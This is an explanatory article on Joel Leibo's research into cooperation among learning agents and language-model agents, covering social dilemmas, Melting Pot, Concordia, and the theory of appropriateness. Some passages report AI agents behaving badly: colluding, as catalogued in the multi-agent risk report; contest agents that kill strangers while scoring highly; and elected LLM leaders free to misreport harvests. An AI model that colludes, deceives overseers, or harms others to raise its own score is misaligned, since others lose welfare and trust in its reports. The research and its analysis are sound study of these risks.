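# Joel Z. Leibo on cooperation between AI agents, and on appropriateness instead of alignment

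## Cooperation and rules among learning agents

Joel Z. Leibo works at Google DeepMind, where he is a senior staff research scientist, and also holds a visiting professorship at King's College London. He studies how groups of agents, human or artificial, come to cooperate. More recently he has argued that AI systems should fit the norms of many different communities instead of serving one set of human values (a view he and his co-authors hold as their own, not the company's). Leibo did his doctorate at MIT with Tomaso Poggio, in computational neuroscience and machine learning, and his early papers were about how brains recognise objects and faces. In a talk at MIT, *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Leibo (2025) saw "some kind of aesthetic level connection" between that work and his current research, but did not give details. The online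 bibliography *Joel Z. Leibo* lists at least 100 papers from 2011 to 2025. He wrote nearly all of them with others, so most of the ideas associated with him are joint work.

The early experiments on cooperation use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At each moment in these experiments, the agent observes a patch of coloured pixels, picks an action such as "step forward" or "turn left", and gets some reward or none. Its policy is the rule that determines how it acts on what it observes. The policy starts out more or less random, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts it to favour actions that led to more reward. Nobody tells the agent what an apple is, or that the other moving pixels are agents too.

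Several such agents in one world can face a social dilemma, in which each gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, explained the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects are held in separate cells. If both keep silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence by a year whatever the other does, so two self-interested suspects both testify, and each serves two years instead of the one they would have served if both had kept silent.

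People often get out of such traps with norms, which are standards of behaviour that a community maintains through sanctions. A sanction is any social response that encourages or discourages behaviour, from a frown to imprisonment.

### From a table of payoffs to a learned policy

Game theorists write a two-player dilemma as a table with four payoffs. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. If one defects on a cooperator, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, started from a standard test, on which the table is a social dilemma when all of these hold:

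- R > P: cooperating together beats defecting together.
- R > S: cooperating together beats being the sucker.
- 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
- Either T > R (greed, since exploiting a cooperator pays best) or P > S (fear, since defecting protects against a defector).

The payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 satisfy R > P (3 > 1), R > S (3 > 0) and 2R > T + S (6 > 4). Greed is present because T > R (4 > 3), and fear because P > S (1 > 0), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Swapping the values of T and R leaves only fear, which gives Stag Hunt. Swapping the original values of P and S instead leaves only greed, which gives Chicken.

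The trouble with the table is that it turns cooperation into a single button. Nobody preserves a fishery by pressing "C". Cooperation takes a long string of small actions, it comes in degrees, and someone who wants to cooperate may simply be bad at it. So Leibo and his co-authors applied the test to whole policies. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two cut-offs. Policies below the lower one count as cooperating and policies above the upper one as defecting. Anything in between counts as neither.
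2. Train agents under different conditions, to get a supply of both kinds.
3. Play the policies against each other in every combination, for whole episodes, and average what each side earns. Rewards further off count for less: at the default setting each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so one that is 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.
4. Put the averages into the table as R, P, S and T, and check the inequalities.

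If these conditions hold, the world is a sequential social dilemma. The researchers decide what counts as defection, which one could object to, but they measure the payoffs from play after the labelling. The payoffs can therefore fail the test, and in some settings they did.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire at a rival is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often they fired. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. Most of the settings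 that passed the dilemma test were prisoner's dilemmas, where one motive for aggression is fear, meaning that an agent facing an aggressive rival does better by being aggressive too. This is a little surprising, but it happens because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

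In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for a joint capture, or widening the radius, led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to meet first and then hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Both games contain prisoner's dilemmas, so they would look the same in a payoff table. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, picking apples requires almost no attention to the other agent, while aiming a beam at a moving target is difficult, so the extra capacity went into fighting. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, so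 the extra capacity went into cooperation.

The comparison shows that the difficulty of carrying out a choice can matter as much as the payoff for making it. It doesn't show whether clever agents are cooperative. The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units each. Other changes to the agents had the same effect in both games. Agents defected more when they gave more weight to future rewards, and less when they learned from a larger store of past experience.

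The paper and DeepMind's announcement of it also differ on what the agents represent. In the announcement, Leibo and colleagues likened them to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economics. The paper's more careful description seems right. Each agent treated the other as part of its environment and did not reason about what the other was learning, and Leibo and colleagues claimed to model only the part of cooperation that arises by habit.

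Leibo's group later included sequential social dilemmas in Melting Pot, a test of how agents behave among unfamiliar partners. Researchers still use these dilemmas as tests, for instance in *SocialJax* (2025), an evaluation suite built from them.

### The pointless taboo

Gathering had no rules for agents to break. Five years later, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, with Leibo as last author, introduced some in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (PNAS, January 2022). They wanted to explain why every society has norms with no material point, such as which gestures are rude or what one may wear on one's head. They call these "silly rules", although the people who live by them don't find them silly and punish violations in earnest. Anthropologists had already suggested that following such rules is an easy way to show membership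 in the group, or that people copy them along with useful customs because nobody can tell which are which. Köster and colleagues proposed that silly rules also give a group practice in complying with rules and enforcing them.

Their agents forage for berries in a small two-dimensional world, eight at a time from a population of 12. A berry is normally worth four points. Pink berries are poisonous. The poison takes effect after 100 steps, and from then on every berry the agent eats is worth only one point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and run into other agents, so it is very hard to learn from experience which berry poisoned it.

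Agents can also punish one another with a beam. The agent that fires it loses 20 points and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked, which means that every other agent sees it change colour but it doesn't see the change itself. Whoever then hits it receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The group as a whole still loses 20 points each time a marked agent is hit, and 55 when an unmarked one is, so a taboo must benefit the group in other ways just to offset the points lost in enforcing it.

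| Condition | Taboo berries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Agents never learned to avoid the poison |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Agents learned to avoid it, and the group earned more than without rules |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | Agents learned to avoid the poison sooner, and the group earned the most for a stretch of training |

Köster and colleagues divided the training period into ten parts and compared the group's total earnings under the two sets of rules in each. The group earned more with the silly rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth parts (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and the fourth and fifth results remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The harmless taboo therefore gave the group a temporary advantage, with no sign that it made the group permanently richer.

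Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helps because it gives the agents more practice at punishing. The agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, which only loses points, then got good at chasing marked ones, and only then learned to leave taboo berries alone. A taboo is easy to learn when punishment follows quickly and reliably, and hard to learn when it doesn't. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately. To an agent, the harmless taboo looks identical to the useful one. With two taboos there are more offenders to practise on, so punishment for eating the harmful berry becomes quicker and surer.

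The researchers checked this account in two ways. First, across 15 separately trained populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and, with 15 populations, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Second, they took agents out of the world at various points in training and put each in a bare room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poison. The weak correlation is a slight problem for the theory, which is about the silly-rule condition, but the populations there all had high punishment and low poisoning, which left little variation to correlate. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence because the experimenters set the rules themselves.

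The experimenters chose the taboos before any learning began, and the program gave agents what the experimenters call a "hefty" reward for punishing anyone it had marked. The experiment therefore cannot explain where norms come from, or why anyone would want to enforce them. The experimenters acknowledge that they have not proved that punishment would evolve, and that 12 agents are too few to represent a human society. They also tested only one silly rule, with one set of rewards and penalties, so it is unknown whether a hundredth such rule would still do more good than harm.

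People can also develop a taboo much faster, without thousands of rounds of punishment. In the experiments of *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first participants in a chain learned only that something, such as eating certain berries, was inadvisable, and then taught the next in line. Teachers increasingly left out the reasons and just said "don't", and by the fourth generation learners took the act to be forbidden and punishable. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* attempts to test in people the assumption that enforcement carries over from one norm to another, by examining whether those who watch others punish some violations infer a rule and apply it to new ones.

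The agents are even less like present AI. They began with no concept of a norm and could not talk, whereas a language model has read a vast amount about norms before it meets another agent, so there is no reason to expect it to need practice with a rule about a harmless berry. Small simulated worlds can still show that a mechanism works at all, and expose causes that a payoff table leaves out. In a blog post with the same title as the PNAS paper, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) pointed out that game theory requires the modeller to know in advance how everyone's choices add up to payoffs, which nobody knows for a forest or a fishery. They cited an earlier study in which agents learned to take turns cleaning a river, as human players did, although the simulated world allowed other arrangements. They hoped that richer simulations might one day help to design a tax code. Leibo's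 team has since changed its tools. In the 2025 talk, he recalled that once language models became easy to work with, the team had to choose between continuing with reinforcement learning and studying cooperation among agents that can speak. They chose agents that can speak, and later built a theory of norms that does not use reward.

### Agents that set one another problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) presents a more speculative idea, that agents who learn alongside one another may keep giving each other new problems to solve. Its example is a person playing Go alone, placing black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white, the same board can occupy millions of people for millennia.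 An agent in a fixed world is like the lone player, so researchers who want cleverer agents have to keep building new worlds by hand, a bottleneck the paper calls the "problem problem". Learning together may get round this, because each time one agent improves, the others face a new problem, and their solutions create another. This self-generated sequence of challenges is called an autocurriculum. It doesn't always lead to progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each strategy gives way to the one that beats it, and the agents go round in circles forever. Programs that learn by playing themselves can fall into the same loop if they forget how to beat their old versions, so successful ones usually train against a large and varied set of past selves. Within months, the term appeared in the title of another paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019).

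### A research agenda

By 2020 some of the people doing this work wanted a field of their own. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, complained that AI research had spent too much of its effort on games like chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. Such games are rare. Of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet when the authors sorted papers by keyword (a rough method, as they admit), they found that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers gave 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, against 2% for economics. They asked for more research on mixed-motive situations, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict, and named four abilities that cooperation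 depends on:

- understanding what others want, believe and can do;
- communicating with them, even when there is reason for mistrust;
- making commitments that others can rely on;
- building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems.

Their examples come from traffic. A self-driving car has to infer whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has seen it, and a driver will let another car cut across only if that car can credibly commit to keep moving.

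Leibo was one of the paper's eight authors, and it was less critical of alignment (making an AI system's behaviour conform to human intentions or values) than he later became. Dafoe and colleagues treated alignment and cooperation as neighbouring problems. They described alignment as "vertical", between a person and the machine that serves them, and cooperation as "horizontal", between parties whose interests all count. Solving the first problem doesn't solve the second, because two perfectly obedient assistants can still fight if their owners want different things. They also noted that cooperative skill can do harm, since a group that cooperates well can use that skill to exclude others, and the ability to make a credible promise is close to the ability to make a credible threat.

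That dark side takes up much more room in Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. By then companies had begun to deploy AI agents that deal with one another, and the report is a catalogue of what could go wrong. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals can end up in conflict, social dilemmas included. Or they can collude, which is a failure of the opposite sort: the agents cooperate perfectly well in a setting, such as a market, where everyone else needs them to compete. Seven risk factors feed these failures:

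- private information;
- network effects, through which a small change in a few agents alters the whole group;
- selection pressures that favour bad behaviour;
- feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other;
- lack of trust and of credible commitments;
- goals or abilities that appear only in the group;
- security holes that open up when many agents interact.

Hammond and colleagues observed that developers were still testing their systems in isolation, and called for tests of agents in groups. Their report has 44 authors and lists Leibo among twelve "major contributors", below the lead author and the organisers. It states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

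On June 11, 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call of up to $10 million for researchers worldwide. The fund is a joint project with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation (which had published the 2025 report) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, supported by Google.org, and is not Leibo's own project. The call, reproduced in Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), is for research on how to keep a world safe when it contains millions of interacting agents built and deployed by many different actors. It lists Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" first among three papers that inspired it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, most multi-agent systems are still teams directed by a single owner. The fund is for the harder case, in which agents answer to different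 owners and share the same digital infrastructure.

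## Melting Pot and Concordia: testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Agents with different owners will usually have been trained separately, which may be a problem. An agent that practises with the same partners for millions of steps can learn their habits instead of learning to cooperate, and a researcher who scores it only with those partners cannot tell which it has learned. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that can distinguish the two by scoring agents with unfamiliar partners. The paper's motivating example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know in advance whether its cars will be a handful among human drivers and rival brands or most of the traffic, so they have to work in both cases.

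### How the test works

Each Melting Pot test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical world and its rules, including the map, where the apples grow, and what a beam does to whoever it hits. The background population is a set of ready-made agents that live there. Developers may train their own agents (the focal population) on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but these agents meet the background population only in the test and cannot learn during it.

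Scenarios come in three modes:

- In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players. This tests whether a group's way of cooperating survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, background players outnumber focal players. This often tests whether a newcomer can pick up the local convention. In one farming game, berries ripen faster the more uniform the crop is, and four visitors who prefer red berries join twelve residents who all plant green. The visitors do best to go along with it.
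- In universalization mode, there are no background players, and every player is a copy of the same focal agent. An agent that eats while others do the cleaning will starve here. Developers could easily train for this mode, so it doesn't test how agents cope with strangers, but it helps to diagnose what went wrong.

The background agents are also trained with reinforcement learning. A designer rewards them for particular events, then uses a simple script to combine the resulting behaviours into, for example, an agent that cleans the river only if others are cleaning. This takes much less work than designing a new game. It applies the idea behind autocurricula, that agents set one another problems, to testing.

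The score is the focal players' mean return, where a player's return is the total reward it earned. Suppose eight players share a world, six focal and two background, so this is resident mode. The returns in this table are invented.

| | Focal returns | Background returns | Score | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8 | 9, 7 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Population B | 13, 12, 12, 12, 12, 11 | 1, 1 | 12 | 9.25 |

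Population B gets the higher score, although the two strangers end up with almost nothing and the eight players together earn less. Leibo and colleagues foresaw this possibility and proposed two secondary measures that might hint at how the agents would treat people: the background players' mean return, and how equally returns are spread among those players. They kept the focal return as the main measure because it is easy to interpret and compare. The obvious alternative, everyone's total return, is useless in zero-sum games because it is always zero.

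### Agents trained to share

DeepMind announced *Melting Pot* in 2021 with 21 substrates and over 85 scenarios. The team tested three learning algorithms, training each agent for a billion steps. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which rewarded agents for their own earnings, and a prosocial version, which rewarded them for the group's average. Scores ran from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The worst was usually an agent acting at random, and the best was usually an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself.

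Prosocial agents did worse overall than selfish ones in this test of social skill. In Stag Hunt, for example, prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions during training but scored closer to random among strangers. They had practised only with other cooperators, so they had learned only to cooperate, and a defector could exploit them. Sharing rewards also makes learning harder, because an agent rewarded for what others do has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and it may learn to do little itself.

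The exception was Clean Up, in which cleaning the river earns nothing, but berries stop growing if nobody does it. Only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random there. Leibo and colleagues concluded that a good agent has to balance selfishness and generosity depending on who its partners are.

The score biases this comparison somewhat because it counts only the focal players' rewards. In an appendix, the team measured how much the background players earned when they were not in the minority. On average, they earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games in which the prosocial agents had never learned their jobs. Training agents to benefit the group therefore made them better partners, though they earned less for themselves.

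A year later, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and let players in the same game have different roles. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall, but higher in several games, including a version of Stag Hunt. The simplest algorithm went from last to first, probably because the team had added a component that rescales rewards, so I would not infer much about cooperation from such rankings. The normalised scores can also mislead. In a game called Coins, acting at random scores so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one kitchen scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the cooks' way.

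### The contest that a hand-written program won

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored in 2023. It used four substrates: Clean Up, the berry-farming game, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and Territory, in which nine players claim walls for reward and can attack their neighbours. Entrants practised on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 hidden ones. For ten days, however, teams could see their scores on 12 of the hidden scenarios and adjust their agents. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight scored above 1.0, the level of the best baseline agent from Melting Pot 2.0.

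The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules, one for each substrate, and involved no learning. In Territory, its agents open with a fixed routine of turns and shots, then treat any neighbour who doesn't perform the same routine as a stranger and hunt it. Another of the top six teams, which trained its agents, had them paint walls in a set pattern as a similar recognition signal.

Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams, like Population B in the invented example, often left the background players badly off, most of all when the agents followed hand-written rules. In one video, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then divide the territory peacefully. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and this behaviour meets only the first half of that definition.

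The organisers had assumed that entrants would use reinforcement learning, which they did not expect to exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for hand-written rules. They concluded that ranking teams on each substrate separately would have been better than averaging, because the top two teams excelled in a few substrates and did very badly in others. The hidden scenarios also resembled the public ones more than the organisers had intended, and they wished they had used several measures of welfare instead of one.

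Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, including Leibo, reanalysed the contest data in *Beyond the high score* (2025) to find out whether the high scorers were good at cooperating. The organisers had tagged each scenario with the social skills it seemed to require, and the analysis kept seven of these skills, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each entry's ability at each skill, plus a "base chance" of doing well when a skill isn't needed. The model calculates an entry's expected score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one per skill. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario requires that skill, and the base chance if it doesn't.

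The high-scoring entries had higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. The contest's best entry got 0.97 for coping as a visitor but only 0.42 for reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Some of the skills are needed in only a few scenarios, so many of the seven factors are just the base chance, and an entry could hardly score well without a high base chance. Small differences in it also have a large effect, since seven factors of 0.85 multiply to 0.32, and seven of 0.79 to only 0.19. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that a high base chance may also just reflect general competence. It is still safe to draw the weaker conclusion that a high score in Melting Pot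 does not by itself show that an agent is good at cooperating.

### Agents that can talk

Melting Pot's agents can't speak, and most human cooperation involves a lot of talking. The organisers therefore based the next contest on Concordia, a program for running text simulations, which Leibo's group also uses to model human society. A game master, itself a language model, narrates the world. An agent playing a merchant might read that a customer has offered one coin for a bruised apple, and reply in ordinary English. The game master then decides what happens next and describes it to the characters who would notice.

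Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, reported on the contest, which took place in late 2024. There were five environments:

- Reality Show: contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- Pub Coordination: friends with different favourites try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
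- Haggling: fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- Labor Collective Action: workers decide whether to strike or keep earning.
- State Formation: two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

Every entry ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so nobody could win by paying for a better one. The 25 teams that reached the evaluation wrote only the surrounding code, which handled tasks such as memory and planning. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers tested the agents on 14 hidden ones with new settings and partners, again in resident and visitor modes.

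The organisers also tried to choose situations in which an agent could do well only by benefiting others too. In the 2023 contest they had required only that it be possible for an agent to do well for itself and others at once, which allowed for the hunters in Territory. But some hidden Concordia scenarios included uncooperative partners, to check that agents could protect themselves.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline, the "rational agent". Scores fell by ten to twenty percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The worst agents stood out for their weakness at enforcing norms by discouraging antisocial behaviour.

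An agent's success also depended heavily on which other agents it played with. The organisers rated agents with Elo, the chess rating system, and then had the five best entries play one another and the baseline. The entry that had come first in the main round, with 1588 points, finished last with 1433, below the baseline. The overall winner had placed fourth in the main round.

The results are a poor guide to what language models can do now. Gemma 2 dates from mid-2024, was small even then, and sometimes produced output unrelated to the task. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, so some of the weakness may come from tuning agents too closely to those. The method, with its hidden partners and its breakdown of scores by skill, has lasted better.

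### Hundreds of assistants

Willis, Zhao and colleagues, including Leibo, provide more recent evidence in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They consider many people whose AI assistants share a resource, such as an online service that slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. Asking a language model for every move would be expensive with so many players, so they had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The program plays the game by itself, and a person can inspect it beforehand.

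They asked for strategies with either a "Collective" attitude, which puts the group first, or a "Selfish" one. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, 9,216 in all. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. In the collective risk game, disaster strikes unless at least half contribute. In the common pool game, they harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

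The researchers first mixed each model's own Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Welfare fell as the Selfish share grew. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was Selfish, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result when most were Selfish. But Gemini failed in the common pool game, where its groups of 64 reached only about half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective.

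Then they let users copy one another. In a population of 512, each user plays four games per generation, looks at a random other user, and may switch to that user's model and attitude. The probability of switching is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is how much better the other user did on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 50% when both did equally well and at most 73%, so the pull of success is fairly gentle. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this:

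| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare here is the group's total reward, scaled from 0% for the lowest possible to 100% for the highest. Small groups probably do better because chance sometimes makes them entirely Collective. Such groups earn a lot, and others copy them. If half of all users are Collective, this happens in a group of four about one time in 16. It almost never happens in a group of 64, so a Selfish user there nearly always has someone to exploit.

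But some of the difference comes from the payoffs. In the public goods game, contributors each give up one point, which becomes two points split among all players. They therefore lose half a point in a group of four but 0.97 points in a group of 64, so players are much more tempted not to contribute in the larger group. This is realistic for a service with many users, but it means the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

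The researchers also used the small, cheap models in each family, and ran them at low reasoning effort to save money. More importantly, the players were anonymous and could not talk, punish or build a reputation. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risk and a reason to create institutions for large populations of assistants.

### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Leibo, tested one such institution. Its language-model agents harvest a shared resource that regrows by a random amount each round, and the simulation ends if they deplete it. At the start of each round, four candidates each write a plan, and the other agents vote. Everyone then harvests in private. Only the winner sees how much each agent took. The winner then reports on this, truthfully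 or not, and opens a discussion.

Electing leaders raised the group's welfare by 55.4% and made the resource last 128.6% longer. Elections also gave better results than a fixed leader or no leader. Unlike the agents in Willis and colleagues' groups, these agents can talk, remember past rounds and call out a leader who lies, so it is unclear how much elections would help hundreds of anonymous assistants.

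The voters most often chose candidates who cared about the group's reward, but such candidates may not make the best leaders. Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, *Port of Mars*, in which less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping a colony alive, possibly because they were more willing to coerce the others into contributing their share.

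## The theory of appropriateness

A language model can play a striking worker or a village elder without being rewarded for it, because it has been trained on a great deal of writing about how such people behave and it continues the text it is given. Leibo and his co-authors think that people work in much the same way. Their theory is about appropriateness, which means fitting what a community expects of a certain kind of actor in a certain situation. Leibo and 13 co-authors first set it out in a long 2024 paper with the same title as the MIT talk. An online index, *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, divides the later work into papers on human behaviour and papers on the governance of AI. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), is the main restatement of the theory among the papers on human behaviour.

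They want to explain five facts about norms:

- Norms depend on context. People may joke about their own father, but a friend who agrees too warmly gives offence.
- Their content is largely arbitrary. Nothing about black makes it the right colour for a funeral. Arbitrary norms can still matter enormously: Russian dissenters once accepted persecution rather than cross themselves with three fingers instead of two.
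- They mostly work automatically. People lower their voices indoors without thinking about it, even when distracted.
- They can change fast. In one experiment, a whole group switched to a new convention once about 25% of its members had adopted it.
- Sanctions keep them up, and even gossip can be one.

### How a pattern becomes an action

In the theory, Alice is an actor playing the part of Alice. She predicts what Alice would do, and then does it. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion. Their model represents everything she sees, remembers and does as text, and it has three components. The network, p, works like a language model: given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The memory, M, stores past experience. The workspace, z, holds roughly what is on her mind at the moment. A decision goes like this:

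1. An observation o enters the workspace, so z = (o).
2. The actor searches M for the memory m that best matches the workspace, and adds it: z = (o, m).
3. The actor asks the network "What kind of situation is this?" and "What kind of person am I?", and adds the answers: z = (o, m, answer 1, answer 2).
4. The actor asks "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The reply is the action a. In symbols, a ~ p(· | z), which means that the network gives every possible action a probability in light of what is in z, and the actor draws one accordingly.
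5. A record of the whole episode goes into M, where it can influence later decisions.

The three questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. Leibo and colleagues claim only that people behave as if they asked themselves these questions, not that they literally do. People also learn which questions to ask, and may ask different ones in different situations.

Suppose Alice knows a good joke about fathers who can't drive. In this invented example, she has a chance to tell it twice.

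| | At home | At the office |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Her brother says Dad has hit the hedge again | A colleague says his father has hit a hedge |
| Memory | Everyone laughed last time she teased Dad | The room went quiet when someone mocked a colleague's mother |
| What kind of situation is this? | A family meal | A chat at work |
| What kind of person am I? | A daughter who teases her father | A colleague, but not a close friend |
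| What does a person such as I do? | Tells the joke | Asks if he is all right |

The joke and the network are the same in both columns, and only the text in the workspace differs. The model never calculates how much Alice would enjoy telling the joke or how much she would mind an awkward silence.

### Conventions, sanctions and norms

Leibo and colleagues follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan in defining a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, meaning mainly because others already do it. They turn this into a thought experiment that replaces a fraction f of an actor's memories of people doing a in some context with memories of people doing a′. The actor is convention-sensitive if replacing them all (f = 1) makes a less likely and a′ more likely, and if a′ becomes steadily more likely as f grows. In the 2024 paper's example, someone whose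 every memory of "hello" became a memory of "duck duck duck" would start greeting people that way.

The new action must differ in meaning from the old one, or the test would be trivial. Two phrases have similar meanings for an actor if swapping one for the other barely changes what the network predicts next. More exactly, the predictions must differ by less than a small threshold ε in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

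A shared convention also needs everyone to play their part. The model multiplies the individual probabilities to get the probability of a joint action. If ten people each do their part 90% of the time, all ten do so only about 35% of the time, so when a convention depends on many people, each of them has to be almost certain to follow it. One person can't replace the convention either, because a single deviant adds very little new precedent.

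A disapproving sanction s is social information that, when added to the context c, makes an action a less likely: p(a | c, s) < p(a | c). It doesn't have to reach its target, unlike the punishment beam in the berry experiment. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully does nothing to the prime minister, but changes the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave. People also have to learn what counts as a sanction. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with Inuit in northern Canada, kept missing her hosts' warnings about displays of emotion, so they had to make the warnings stronger and stronger.

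The definition of a norm combines the two ideas. A behaviour is normative when a generically conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. "Generically" means that the pattern holds among strangers across a society, not just within a family or a group of friends. Only the sanctioning has to be conventional. Skilful woodworking can be normative because people praise it, but carpenters don't copy good technique merely because others use it, so it isn't a convention.

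The fifth fact is true by this definition, so it is no evidence for the theory. The theory does more to explain arbitrariness. If precedent is enough to keep people sanctioning something, they can go on sanctioning almost anything, even eating harmless berries.

### Rules in memory and habits in the network

Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, are those people can state in words that the whole community shares. A newly learned explicit norm is stored in memory and affects behaviour only when the actor retrieves it into the workspace. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are hard to state, although people in one culture mostly agree on who is standing too close. Implicit norms are stored in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so they affect behaviour without being retrieved.

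Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple. If she remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembers that apples are forbidden, she will tend to avoid them on other occasions too. But if there is a plate instead of the banana, she knows that plates are inedible without having to recall a memory.

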